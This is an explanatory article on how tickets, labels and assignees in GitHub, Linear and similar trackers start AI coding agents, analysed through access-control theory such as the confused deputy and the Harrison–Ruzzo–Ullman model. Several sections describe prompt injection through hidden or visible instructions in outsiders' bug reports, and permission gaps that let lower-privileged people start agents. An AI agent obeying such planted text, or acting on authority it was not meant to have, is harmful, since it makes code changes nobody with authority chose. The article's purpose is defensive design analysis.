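# How Tickets, Labels and Assignees Give AI Agents Their Authority

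## How a ticket can set an AI agent to work

An issue tracker is a shared database of the work a team has to do. Each entry, called an issue or a ticket depending on the product, describes one piece of work, such as a fault to repair or a feature to build. GitHub, the largest site for hosting software code, has a built-in tracker, while Linear and Jira are trackers that companies buy separately. For most of their history, trackers coordinated people. In 2025 GitHub launched a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a programming task by itself. A developer starts the agent by assigning it an issue, just as they would assign one to a colleague. Linear's *Assign and delegate issues* describes a similar arrangement, in which a person stays the assignee and remains responsible while a separate field names the agent that does the work.

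A ticket consists of text and fields. The text is the title, description and comments, and anyone allowed to write there can write anything. The fields (author, label, assignee, status, priority and queue) hold short values, mostly picked from a list, and make up the ticket's task metadata. The tracker has rules about who may change each field, and it keeps a history of the changes. A trigger field is one whose change starts an agent or alters what the agent may do. A wrong value in a trigger field can make an agent change code for a task that nobody with power over the code chose, whereas a wrong label on an ordinary ticket wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

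### Who may do what on GitHub

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which holds the code, its history and its issues. People propose changes through a pull request, a set of edits on a separate line of development (a branch) that others can read and discuss before somebody merges it into the main version. Each person's role determines what they may do. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, shown in this table from least access to most. Each role adds to the powers of the one above it.

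| Role | Power over issues | Power over code |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open issues, comment, close one's own issues | Copy the code and propose changes from the copy |
| Triage | Apply and remove existing labels; assign, close and reopen any issue | Request reviews of pull requests, but not push or merge |
| Write | Create and delete labels; edit other people's comments | Push changes, approve and merge pull requests, run workflows, manage stored secrets |
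| Maintain | Limit who may interact with the repository | Push to protected branches, which carry extra rules |
| Admin | Delete issues | Set the rules for protected branches, merge without an approving review, hand out roles |

In a public repository, a stranger with a GitHub account can do roughly what the read role allows. A maintainer, in the everyday sense of someone the project trusts to change code and approve other people's changes, has write access or higher.

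Before October 2019, GitHub had no triage role, only read, write and admin. A project that wanted help sorting its issues had to give the helper full permission to modify the source code, as GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) explained. The triage role let people sort issues without that permission. Projects can safely give it to many people as long as labels and assignees have no effect on code. That condition no longer holds once a project lets a label start a coding agent, but the table of roles doesn't show the change.

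### One bug report, from filing to merge

Whenever something in a repository changes, GitHub emits an event, a message that names the kind of change and the account that caused it, called the actor. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists events and the jobs to do when they occur. Projects use workflows mostly for continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), the automatic testing, building and release of software. A run is one execution of a workflow or an agent. Almost any change to a ticket can start a run. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists twenty kinds of change to an issue, including opening it, labelling it, assigning it and setting the value of a custom field.

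A run needs credentials before it can do anything. GitHub issues it a token, which works like a temporary password. The workflow can also use secrets, which are longer-lived keys the project has stored, for example to publish a release.

Suppose a public project makes a tool for exporting invoices to a spreadsheet. Lena, who uses the tool but has no role in the project, notices that every export is missing its last row.

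Lena opens an issue. GitHub records her as the issue's author and as the actor in the "opened" event. The project has a workflow that replies to new issues by asking for the version number, so her issue starts a run. When the job starts, GitHub creates a token for it, the GITHUB_TOKEN. According to GitHub, the token works only on that repository and expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The token belongs to an app that GitHub installs on the repository, so the reply comes from a bot and not from Lena. GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's main branch, so she cannot choose what the run does. Still, she has started a run with powers she does not have herself. This run needs no secrets, and the worst it could do is post a silly comment.

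Marek, who has the triage role, reads the report and adds two labels, "bug" and "export". GitHub emits a "labeled" event for each one, with Marek as the actor. A workflow that listens for labels therefore runs twice, and each job gets a fresh token. If Lena's issue had arrived with both labels already on it, a workflow listening for both opened and labeled issues would have run three times, as GitHub points out. The workflow file determines the token's permissions and which secrets the job receives. If the project had written this workflow to launch an agent, Marek would have launched it by adding the labels, even though his triage role doesn't let him change the code.

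GitHub limits chain reactions between workflows. When a run changes something with its GITHUB_TOKEN, the resulting event usually doesn't start another run. For example, a workflow that adds a label with that token does not trigger the workflow that runs when labels are added. This limit applies only to the GITHUB_TOKEN. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* notes that changes made with an app's own token or a person's access token can start further runs.

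Aisha, who has write access, then opens the list of assignees and picks Copilot, GitHub's agent. The assignee field changes, the event is "assigned", and Aisha is the actor. Marek could have assigned the issue to any human colleague but not to Copilot, because only people with write access can assign the agent, according to GitHub (2025). GitHub's user instructions say that on assignment the agent receives the title, the description, the existing comments and any instructions that Aisha adds. It does not receive later comments on the issue. GitHub's 2025 post adds that the agent reads only comments written by people with write access. It still receives Lena's description, since that is the task.

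The agent runs in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers, behind a firewall. It can read the repository but can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. GitHub revokes the agent's token when the session ends. It doesn't automatically give the agent the project's CI secrets, though a project can choose to share some. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists limits of one repository, one pull request and 59 minutes per task.

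Copilot finds the fault and opens a draft pull request. The pull request lists Copilot as its author and as the actor of the "opened" event, and the commits (the saved changes) list Aisha as co-author. The project's tests would normally start at this point if a human had opened the pull request, but GitHub holds Copilot's back until someone with write access approves the run, because workflows can have access to sensitive secrets. GitHub advises that person to check any changes to the workflow files with particular care. Once Aisha approves the run, the agent's code runs with whatever token and secrets the test workflow gets. A project can turn off this approval requirement.

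Aisha cannot give the approving review because she asked for the work. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this keeps the review independent. Tomás, who also has write access, approves the change and merges it. The pull request's status changes to merged, with Tomás as the actor. GitHub emits a "closed" event for the pull request and a "push" event for the main branch. If the project publishes a new version on every push, the publishing run gets its own token and the publishing key. Lena's complaint has led to a change in the program that other people install, and three members of the project made a decision along the way.

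### Who sets the field, whose permission counts, what the run can do

Each trigger in this story has three properties that are easy to confuse: who may set the field, whose permission the platform checks (if anyone's), and what the run can then do. When Aisha assigned Copilot, GitHub checked her access, and the agent could do no more to the code than she could. Marek's role lets him set labels, but the "labeled" event starts the workflow without checking whether he could have done the workflow's job himself, so the workflow's author has to write that check.

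The gap can be wider where nobody starts the agent by hand. In June 2026, GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or when someone opens an issue or a pull request. They work only in private and internal repositories. Anyone with write access can create one and pick the tools that the agent may use, according to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*. By default, an automation ignores events from people without write access. If a project switches that filter off, a person with read access can start a run by opening an issue, and the run uses the tools that the automation's creator selected, perhaps months before. GitHub attributes the resulting code to the creator, who cannot approve it. Administrators can see the agent's sessions but not the automation itself, so they cannot get a full list of what a new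 issue might set off from GitHub's settings pages alone.

The record of events identifies the actor, but it is less useful for identifying the requester, the person or program whose wish the run carries out. In 2025, GitHub raised this problem about its own agent, asking "who issued the directive" when one person files an issue and another assigns it to Copilot. GitHub's rule gives the agent the permissions of the user who started it, and the record names both that user and the agent. This rule is sensible for accountability, but the wish may still have come from the person who filed the issue. SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code, warns developers of a related risk in workflows that trust the recorded actor, which may be a bot that an outsider induced to make the change. Security researchers call such a bot a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to serve someone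 who lacks it.

Which actor a run gets its permissions from is a design decision. Until July 2022, GitHub gave a repeated run the secrets and permissions of the person who repeated it. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) announced a switch to those of the original run's actor, so that a run would have the same privileges each time.

None of these checks covers the ticket's text. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both instructions and reading material as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Lena could not assign Copilot, but she wrote the description that Copilot read once Aisha had assigned it. GitHub's 2025 post considers a description that contains instructions in invisible characters, so the maintainer sees an ordinary bug report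 while the agent also receives the hidden instructions. GitHub tries to strip such characters before the agent gets the text. Visible instructions, such as a line halfway down a long error log, can still get through if the maintainer doesn't read to the end. If a project wants the agent to fix faults that outsiders report, it has to let the agent read what they wrote. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that agents in CI/CD must consume untrusted inputs and make decisions while they run, and concludes that they need new guardrails.

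### How much of this now happens

In March 2026, Linear's *Issue tracking is dead* reported that more than 75% of the company's enterprise customers' workspaces had a coding agent installed. It also reported that, over the previous three months, agents had written nearly 25% of new issues and the volume of work they completed had grown fivefold.

The share has since doubled. Linear's *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026) reports that AI created 2.435 million issues in the week of August 3, 2026, against 2.481 million from people and conventional integrations. AI's share was 49.5%, up from about 4% in the corresponding week of 2025, even though the count from people and integrations also roughly doubled. The data cover only Linear's paying customers. They also combine issues created by agents with issues that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI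 models to other software. Some of those will be issues that a person dictated to an assistant, so an issue counted as AI-created may still be one that a person asked for.

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) takes these figures from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), a report on activity across the site, and puts September's number at 110 million. Developers can also run agents from a laptop without a ticket, so the share started by tickets must be smaller.

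An agent can therefore replace Lena, and a rule Aisha. Linear lets teams on its higher plans write triage rules that delegate an incoming issue to an agent based on the issue's team, status or label. One program can then write a ticket and another can start work on it before any person has opened it.

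## What access-control theory says about who may set a field

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data. Its researchers studied problems like Marek's label decades before language models were connected to issue trackers. Their theory helps determine whether Marek, who may set a label but not change code, has in effect gained the power of the agent his label starts, and it offers several ways to prevent that.

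### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX with statistics on which language features people used, so the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

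The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a fault in each. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, because someone with proper access to that directory might want output there. If it refused the billing file by name, the other sensitive files would still be exposed, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers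 granted the licence. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A project that attaches an agent to an old label would similarly have to examine every situation in which that label gets set.

According to Hardy, the compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, a later summary of the note, describes the licence as "ambient authority", meaning power that covers everything a program does without the program having to select it for each action. A coding agent's token is usually ambient in this sense. Within its limits, the token covers both the edit that the maintainer wanted and an edit that a stranger suggested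 in a bug report.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could then ask to open the debugging file using only the user's authority, and that request would fail if the file was the billing file. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and permit their holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file but none for the rest of SYSX, and the user would give it a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to give, so the accident could not happen. Hardy also reported that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, although his employer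 made a capability system, KeyKOS, and had an interest in the comparison.

A label works like the file name that the user typed. It identifies a piece of work, but the agent's permission to do that work comes from elsewhere. In a capability design, whoever started the run would give the agent their own permissions for that item. Marek couldn't authorize a code change this way, because he has no permission to change code.

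### One label in an access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives a notation for checking such cases. An access matrix has a row for each subject (a person or program that acts) and a column for each object (a thing acted upon). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command adds or removes rights, subjects or objects if the required rights are present in specific cells.

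When an outsider writes an issue, the work involves three objects: the issue's text, its label, and the code that a fix would change.

| | Issue text | Label | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | read, write | – | read |
| Triager | read | set | read |
| Maintainer | read, write | set | read, write |
| Agent | read | respond | read, write |

"Respond" stands for the project's rule that the agent starts work, with its own write permission, as soon as somebody sets the label. As a command, the rule is:

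*If "set" is in (person, label), "respond" is in (agent, label) and "write" is in (agent, code), then enter "write" in (person, code).*

The triager meets all three conditions, so the command adds "write" to a cell that previously held only "read". Anyone who may set the label can use the agent's power over the labelled item. The command gives nothing to the maintainer, who already has "write", or to the outsider, who fails the first condition.

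This follows an example in the 1976 paper, where one subject reads a file "indirectly" through another subject that has the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues' command enters the read right and immediately deletes it. They still counted this as access, because in a real system the data would move between those two steps. Here the entry stays, because the triager's power lasts as long as the rule does.

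The new entry overstates the triager's control, because the triager can cause a change to the code but doesn't choose the change. The matrix has no place for the content of the request, which comes mostly from the outsider, who can write the issue's text but cannot start the agent. Together they can get code written that neither could write alone, and the triager may not know this is happening.

Harrison and colleagues then asked whether, given a starting matrix and a set of commands, any sequence of those commands can put a particular right in a cell that didn't have it before. They called this the safety question, and said the system "leaks" the right if the answer is yes. They pointed out that a leak need not be bad, since any useful system lets people pass on some rights. One should therefore remove the subjects one trusts not to pass the right on before asking the question.

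In the label example, that means removing the maintainer but keeping the agent. The project trusts the agent with the code, but it can't rely on the agent to refuse, because the agent will use its power for anyone who can set the label. If the agent's row were removed, the command's conditions could never hold, and the check would wrongly find no leak.

The question is about sequences because harmless-looking rules can combine. Suppose the project adds a program, perhaps intended as a filing aid, that labels new issues according to their wording. An outsider can get a label set by writing an issue, which amounts to having "set" in the label column. The original rule then gives the outsider "write" in the code column.

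### Which systems have a computable answer

Harrison and colleagues proved that the general safety question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every protection system and every starting matrix. Their proof builds a matrix that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on an endless tape. A subject stands for each cell of the tape, and rights record the order of the cells, the symbols on them and the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for every machine. They also showed that for at least one protection system with fixed commands, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix.

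The answer depends on the kind of system. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* add a result that Harrison and Ruzzo published in 1978 for monotonic systems, in which commands never remove anything. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976.

| Kind of system | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
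|---|---|
| Any commands, with new subjects and objects allowed | No |
| Monotonic | No |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, but NP-complete if the commands are part of the problem |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but complete for polynomial space |
| The system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

No known method for solving problems that are "NP-complete" or "complete for polynomial space" stays fast as the matrix grows. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof about systems with single-operation commands, which wrongly treated those systems as monotonic. Tripunitara and Li supplied a corrected proof.

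The label rule performs a single operation, so on its own it belongs to a class with an algorithm. An issue tracker as a whole falls outside that class because some commands need more than one operation. A command that opens an issue, for example, has to create the issue and give its author rights over it. Harrison and colleagues called the single-operation class "not terribly realistic".

A project can still check its own rules. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every system, but Harrison and colleagues stressed that people can still settle particular cases. Anyone can check the four rows above by hand, but the work grows quickly. Twelve cells and four kinds of right already allow 2^48, or about 281 trillion, different matrices, even if the label rule can reach only a few of them. The project also has to repeat the check whenever somebody installs an app or adds a workflow.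 A project that wants a lasting answer does better to keep its rules few and simple than to look for a more sophisticated checker.

### Who hands out roles, and who vouches for labels

Large organisations attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles, as GitHub does with its triage and write roles, rather than filling in an access matrix cell by cell. Somebody then has to decide who may assign whom to which role. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) found that several existing systems handled this crudely. A junior security officer put in charge of certain roles effectively owned them, and could add anybody to them and change the roles' permissions.

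Their model separates these powers and attaches conditions to them. It authorises assignments through a relation, can_assign(x, y, Z), meaning that a member of administrative role x may put a user who meets condition y into any role in the set Z. In their example, Alice is the security officer for one engineering project. She can make Bob an engineer, a production engineer or a quality engineer on that project, because he already belongs to the engineering department. She cannot make him project lead. She also cannot give Charlie any role on the project, because he isn't in the department. Even the senior security officer has to enrol a newcomer in the department before promoting them. Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being or an autonomous agent, so their 1999 model could already include a coding agent.

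A label that starts an agent works much like a role assignment, but for a ticket instead of a person, because it puts the ticket in the class of things the agent may act on. The same kind of condition can apply to setting the label. A project could let triagers set it only on issues that a maintainer has already marked as reviewed. Triagers would still decide which of those issues to send to the agent and when, but someone with power over the code would have approved each one first.

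Labels match attribute-based access control even more closely. The standard description is *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In such a system, a policy grants or denies access based on attributes of the person asking, attributes of the object and conditions such as the time of day. One example in the guide lets every nurse practitioner in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. Nobody has to list each nurse beside each record, and an administrator can change who gets access by changing an attribute, without editing the policy. "If the label is 'fix', the agent may change the code" is a policy of this type, and the label is an attribute of the object.

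The convenience requires trusting more people. An access list depends mainly on the owner or administrator who maintains it, while an attribute-based decision depends on whoever wrote the policy and everyone who can supply one of the attributes. Hu and colleagues therefore wanted each attribute to come from a recognised authority. For instance, the security office should set a person's clearance, and nobody should be able to alter their own. They also said that the person asking for access to an object must not be able to change its attributes to get the answer they want.

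Hu and colleagues also noted that object attributes often come from processes that have nothing to do with security. Labels are an example, since projects create them to sort issues. The guide recommends keeping information about each attribute, such as who set it, when, and how far to trust that source. Trackers already record who set a label, so a workflow could look up that person's role before it starts the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction for language-model agents, where information can inform a decision without granting any authority.

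Attributes also make auditing harder. To find out in advance who can access an object, an organisation might have to simulate a request from everyone it knows of. GitHub administrators face a similar problem when they try to list everything a new issue might trigger.

### What the agent has read

Restricting the label to maintainers may not be enough, because the agent still reads text that a stranger wrote. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba's MITRE report for the US Air Force, addresses this kind of danger by trying to prevent improper changes, whereas earlier military models had aimed to keep secrets from leaking. The report compares a direct threat to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison in somebody's food. By that distinction, a bug report with hidden instructions is an indirect threat.

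Biba gave every subject and object an integrity level. For an object, the level reflects how much damage an improper change could do. For a subject, it reflects how far the organisation trusts the person behind it. His low-water-mark policy has three rules, where *il* is the integrity level, *s* a subject and *o* an object:

- When *s* reads *o*, the level of *s* becomes min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*)).
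- *s* may modify *o* only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*).
- *s*₁ may invoke *s*₂ only if *il*(*s*₂) ≤ *il*(*s*₁).

Together they guarantee that information never travels, by any chain of reading and writing, from an object to one at a higher level.

Suppose the outsider and the issue text are at level 1, the triager is at level 2, and the maintainer, the agent and the code are at level 3. Setting the label invokes the agent, so the third rule prevents the triager from setting it, because the triager's level is lower than the agent's. Biba included that rule to prevent people from doing indirect damage by activating a more privileged program. A maintainer may invoke the agent, but once the agent reads the issue it drops to level 1, and the second rule prevents it from changing the code.

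The policy has blocked both the attack and the bug fix. MITRE conceded that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, since a program that reads the wrong file can lose access to its own work and can recover only by starting over.

Biba also described a ring policy, under which a subject may read anything and keep its integrity level. According to a Purdue University lecture on his models, this policy relies on subjects processing their inputs correctly. A program that copies a bug report into a database might do so, but a language model that can't reliably tell instructions from reading material doesn't. An agent that reads strangers' text therefore needs either less power afterwards or a trusted person to check its output. GitHub has built integrity levels into its agentic workflows.

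### Junior staff still have to route work

Read strictly, much of this theory would let only maintainers set a label that starts an agent. Organisations have good reason to object, because they want junior staff to route work. If only people with write access can set the useful labels, the maintainers of a busy project will be tempted to give more people write access, which defeats the purpose of the triage role. Sandhu and colleagues recognised this pressure. They thought a small central team could not realistically manage thousands of users and roles, so they designed their model to spread the work without losing control of the policy.

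The strict reading also treats legitimate delegation as a fault. Tymshare's compiler was right to update the statistics file for users who should not have been able to write to it themselves. People build deputies so that others can get something done without holding the power to do it. A maintainer who connects a label to an agent, knowing that triagers will set it and accepting what the agent can then do, is delegating. The matrix shows the same new entry whether the maintainer intended it or never thought about it. The check is still worth making because it brings the entry to somebody's attention.

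Where the delegation goes too far, a project can require a second person to take part. Accountants call this separation of duty. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a cheque that both a clerk and a manager must take part in issuing. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson made the principle central to computer security for businesses. They argued that levels like Biba's were not enough for a company, because it also has to control which procedures change its records and divide those procedures among different people.

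An organisation can apply the principle by barring anyone from holding both jobs, or by tracking who does what in each transaction. Under the second approach, a clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but never do both for the same voucher. This suits a small project, where the same few people take turns at everything. GitHub's rule that Aisha cannot approve the pull request she asked Copilot to write works this way. For a trigger label, the triager would propose the run and a maintainer would approve it. The approval has to come from a different person, because a bot that the triager can also trigger adds no protection. This takes a maintainer's time on every ticket, and it protects very little if the maintainer approves without reading.

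*Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) offers a more precise way to divide authority. It starts from signatures on paper forms. Any sales clerk may be entitled to sign sales orders, but one clerk, Tom, signs order 1208, and his signature permits certain actions on that order for a limited time. The paper's equivalent of a signature, the authorization-step, lists the people who may grant it, records who does, and holds the permissions it activates.

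In the older models, a permission is a combination of a subject, an object and an action, so the set of permissions P satisfies P ⊆ S × O × A. Thomas and Sandhu added a limit on use, U, and the authorization-step, AS, which gives P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS. Each use of a permission lowers its count, and the system withdraws the permission when the count runs out. The system can also suspend or revoke a step while the work is under way. Thomas and Sandhu warned that without such controls, systems tend to grant permissions too early or too late and leave them active long after the task is over.

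Under this scheme, a triager's label could permit the agent to prepare one change for one issue within the next hour. Each step's permissions are kept separate from other steps', so the agent couldn't use them on a different issue. A project could also combine the triager's step with a maintainer's. The combined authorization would take effect only when both steps were valid, and it would lapse if either person withdrew.

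The simplest remedy is to give the run less power. A project can split the code column of the matrix into "proposed change" and "main version", and let the agent write only to the proposal. The triager's label then gives them the power to have a proposal written, and in a public project any stranger can already write one from their own copy of the code. A full matrix would also need columns for the secrets and network connections available to the run, since an agent that can't change the main version may still be able to read a publishing key. If those are closed off too, junior staff can route as much work as they like, and maintainers can focus on reviewing the merge, where the proposal becomes part of the product, instead of approving every run.

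### Possibility and frequency

All of these results concern what can happen, and the answer to the safety question doesn't depend on how often a leak would occur. The matrix doesn't show what share of projects have connected a label to a powerful agent, or how often a model follows an instruction in a bug report. Those numbers can come only from incidents, tests and scans of real repositories.

A system can also break a formal rule and work well. Nash and Poland examined a commercial product that many firms used to protect financial transactions. They found that it enforced a sensible, well-defined policy, including separation of duty, but met neither the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria nor the rules of Clark and Wilson. There was even less evidence for task-based authorization in 1997, when Thomas and Sandhu were still building their prototype.

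## What the makers' documentation says about which fields start an agent

In theory, a label may carry more power than the person who sets it. Whether it does in a particular product depends on that product's rules, which the makers publish in their documentation. Documentation is good evidence of what a maker intends, including who should be able to start an agent and what the agent should then be able to do, but it can't show whether the code enforces those rules. Public reports describe failures in two of the checks covered here, the permission check in Claude Code Action and the assignment of issues to Copilot.

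Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs the company's coding agent inside a project's own GitHub workflows, and Anthropic's *Usage* lists the fields that can start it. Linear's *Agent platform* covers agents that customers build themselves or get from other companies. Symphony is a design for running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from a tracker. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain how their team at OpenAI built Symphony and reproduce most of its specification in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, published on April 27, 2026. The table compares these three with Copilot, which has one set of rules for issues that a person assigns and another for automations.

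| | Copilot, started by a person | Copilot automations | Claude Code Action | Agents in Linear | Symphony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the agent | An assignee or a mention | A schedule, a new issue or pull request, new commits, or a comment with chosen text | A label, an assignee, a mention, or any event the workflow lists | A delegate or a mention | A ticket's status |
| Who may set it | People with write access | Anyone who can open an issue or pull request, or comment | For labels and assignees, the triage role or higher; for mentions, anyone who can comment | Anyone with access to the team | Anyone who can change the status in Linear |
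| Whose permission counts | The person who asks | By default, the person who caused the event | The actor in the event | The person who delegates, for access to the team only | Nobody's, unless the implementer adds a check |
| Identity of the agent | Copilot, with the requester as co-author | Work credited to the automation's creator | Anthropic's GitHub app | An app user in Linear | A Codex session that uses Symphony's Linear account |
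| Powers | Push to one branch, open a draft pull request | The tools its creator picked, in one repository | Read and write code, issues and pull requests | Whatever an administrator granted at installation | Whatever the implementer allows |
| Who answers for the result | The requester reviews it, but somebody else must give any required approval | The creator, who cannot approve it | Whoever reviews the change before merging | The human assignee | Human reviewers, whom each organisation chooses |

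### Copilot and the person who asks

GitHub's page on risks and mitigations says the write-access rule is meant to limit the damage that an agent with push access could do. The rule also covers less visible ways of starting Copilot. Visual Studio Code's *GitHub Copilot coding agent* says developers can hand over a task from a chat window or a "TODO" note in the code, and lists write access as a prerequisite for using the agent. People can also mention Copilot in a comment on a pull request. If it doesn't respond, GitHub suggests that the person may lack write access, and notes that Copilot ignores mentions on closed pull requests. Everyone who can start Copilot in these ways could already push changes by hand, so starting it gives them no new power over the code.

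GitHub doesn't show the agent comments written by people without write access, and it also removes HTML comments, which browsers don't display. A stranger can therefore reach the agent mainly through the issue's title and description, and Aisha can read both before she assigns the issue.

Copilot can push to one branch per task, usually a new one. If someone mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch, which may contain a colleague's work. The project's rules for protected branches still apply. Copilot cannot mark its own draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it. Before finishing, it checks its code for security faults, exposed passwords and dependencies with known vulnerabilities, although a project can turn these checks off.

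GitHub's *Application card* says the user is responsible for reviewing and validating what the agent produces. Copilot accordingly asks the requester for a review when it finishes, even though GitHub's page on risks says that person can't approve the pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says only that the requester's approval doesn't count towards the number a repository requires. This narrower rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals, so Aisha could apparently merge Copilot's change there on her own. A project with a single maintainer would have to work this way.

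Automations follow the same write-access rule by default. Since August 2026, a comment on an issue or pull request can start one, as GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) announced. The automation's creator chooses the text that the comment must contain. That text works much like a label, except that anyone able to comment can apply it. GitHub's default filter keeps outsiders from using it to start the automation. The filter depends on a repository-wide setting, which GitHub tells people to turn off if they want outsiders' events to start automations.

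An automation is also harder to check than a workflow file. GitHub stores automations outside the repository's contents, so they have no version history there and nobody reviews them through a pull request. A project that reviews every change to its workflow files could still have an automation that only its creator has read.

### Claude Code Action and the account behind the event

Someone with admin access installs Anthropic's action, and a workflow file determines what can start it. The sample file lists new, assigned and labelled issues, as well as comments and reviews. The project can choose a label, an assignee and a phrase that start Claude. The phrase is "@claude" by default, and it works in a comment, a review, or the title or body of a new issue. If the file contains a standing instruction, Claude starts on every event the file lists, even without a mention.

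Anthropic explains that the action checks the actor before Claude starts. On issue and pull request events, the actor must have write access to the repository. On every event, the actor must also be human or a bot that the project has listed as an exception. If the actor fails either check, the run fails.

With this product, GitHub lets Marek add the label, and the event starts the workflow, but the action checks his role and stops before Claude does anything because he has only the triage role. In the access matrix, this check adds a condition to the label rule that requires "write" to be in (person, code) already. The rule can then enter "write" only in a cell that already contains it, so nobody gains power by setting the label. The project still depends on the action to make the check, because GitHub would have let the workflow continue.

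The check applies to the actor, who may not be the person who wrote the request. If Lena writes "@claude" in a new bug report, she is the actor and the run fails. If Aisha adds the label to the same report, she is the actor, so the run goes ahead and Claude reads Lena's text. OpenAI's *Security* describes a similar check in its equivalent action for Codex, which by default only people with write access can run. Pipedrive's *Security*, which covers that company's copy of the action, describes how someone with write access can start Codex on a stranger's text by labelling the stranger's issue. A maintainer who adds such a label is vouching for the text, even if they haven't read it.

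Projects can relax both of Anthropic's checks. One setting, which Anthropic marks "RISKY", exempts named users or everyone from needing write access. It works only if the project supplies its own GitHub token. Another setting admits bots, by name or all at once. Anthropic warns that if a public repository admits all bots, outside apps may be able to start Claude. OpenAI is stricter and requires projects to list each custom trusted bot by name. Anthropic says it checks that the actor is human to stop bots from triggering Claude in a loop. The check also keeps an outsider from starting Claude through a labelling bot, unless the project has admitted that bot.

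Scheduled runs, which no user triggers directly, skip the check for write access. The human check still applies to the user GitHub attributes the run to, usually the person who last edited the schedule, even if they changed only the hour.

Anthropic's defaults also let Claude read more than Copilot can. Claude receives comments from everyone unless the project lists accounts to include or exclude. The lists consist of usernames, with a wildcard for bots, so a project can't simply exclude everyone without write access. On a busy public issue, new commenters can appear faster than a maintainer can exclude them, so a short list of accounts to include is safer.

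Once started, Claude acts through a GitHub App, which is an integration with its own identity and permissions. The action needs permission to read and write code, issues and pull requests. Anthropic's app requests more because it also serves the company's other products, and GitHub doesn't let a project accept only some of an app's permissions. A project that wants to grant only those three has to create its own app. The check on Aisha therefore determines whether Claude may start, but her role doesn't set Claude's permissions. This makes little difference for someone with write access, but if a project exempted Marek from the check, he could start an agent with permissions he lacks.

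A project can also pay for Claude with a token from a developer's own subscription. Every run then uses that subscription, no matter who started it. Anthropic recommends an organisation's key instead for a secret that several repositories share.

According to Anthropic's troubleshooting advice, commits that Claude makes through the app can start the project's tests. GitHub holds Copilot's test runs until a person approves them, but Anthropic's setup instructions include no such step. In them, Anthropic advises projects to review Claude's changes before merging and doesn't exclude the person who requested a change from reviewing it. A project that wants an independent reviewer has to require one in its own approval rules.

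### Delegate and assignee in Linear

In Linear, the agent is the delegate and a person remains the assignee, so anyone looking at an issue can tell who is doing the work and who is responsible for it. The issue stays in the "My issues" list of the person who delegated it. Teams can filter issues by delegate and measure how much work each agent gets.

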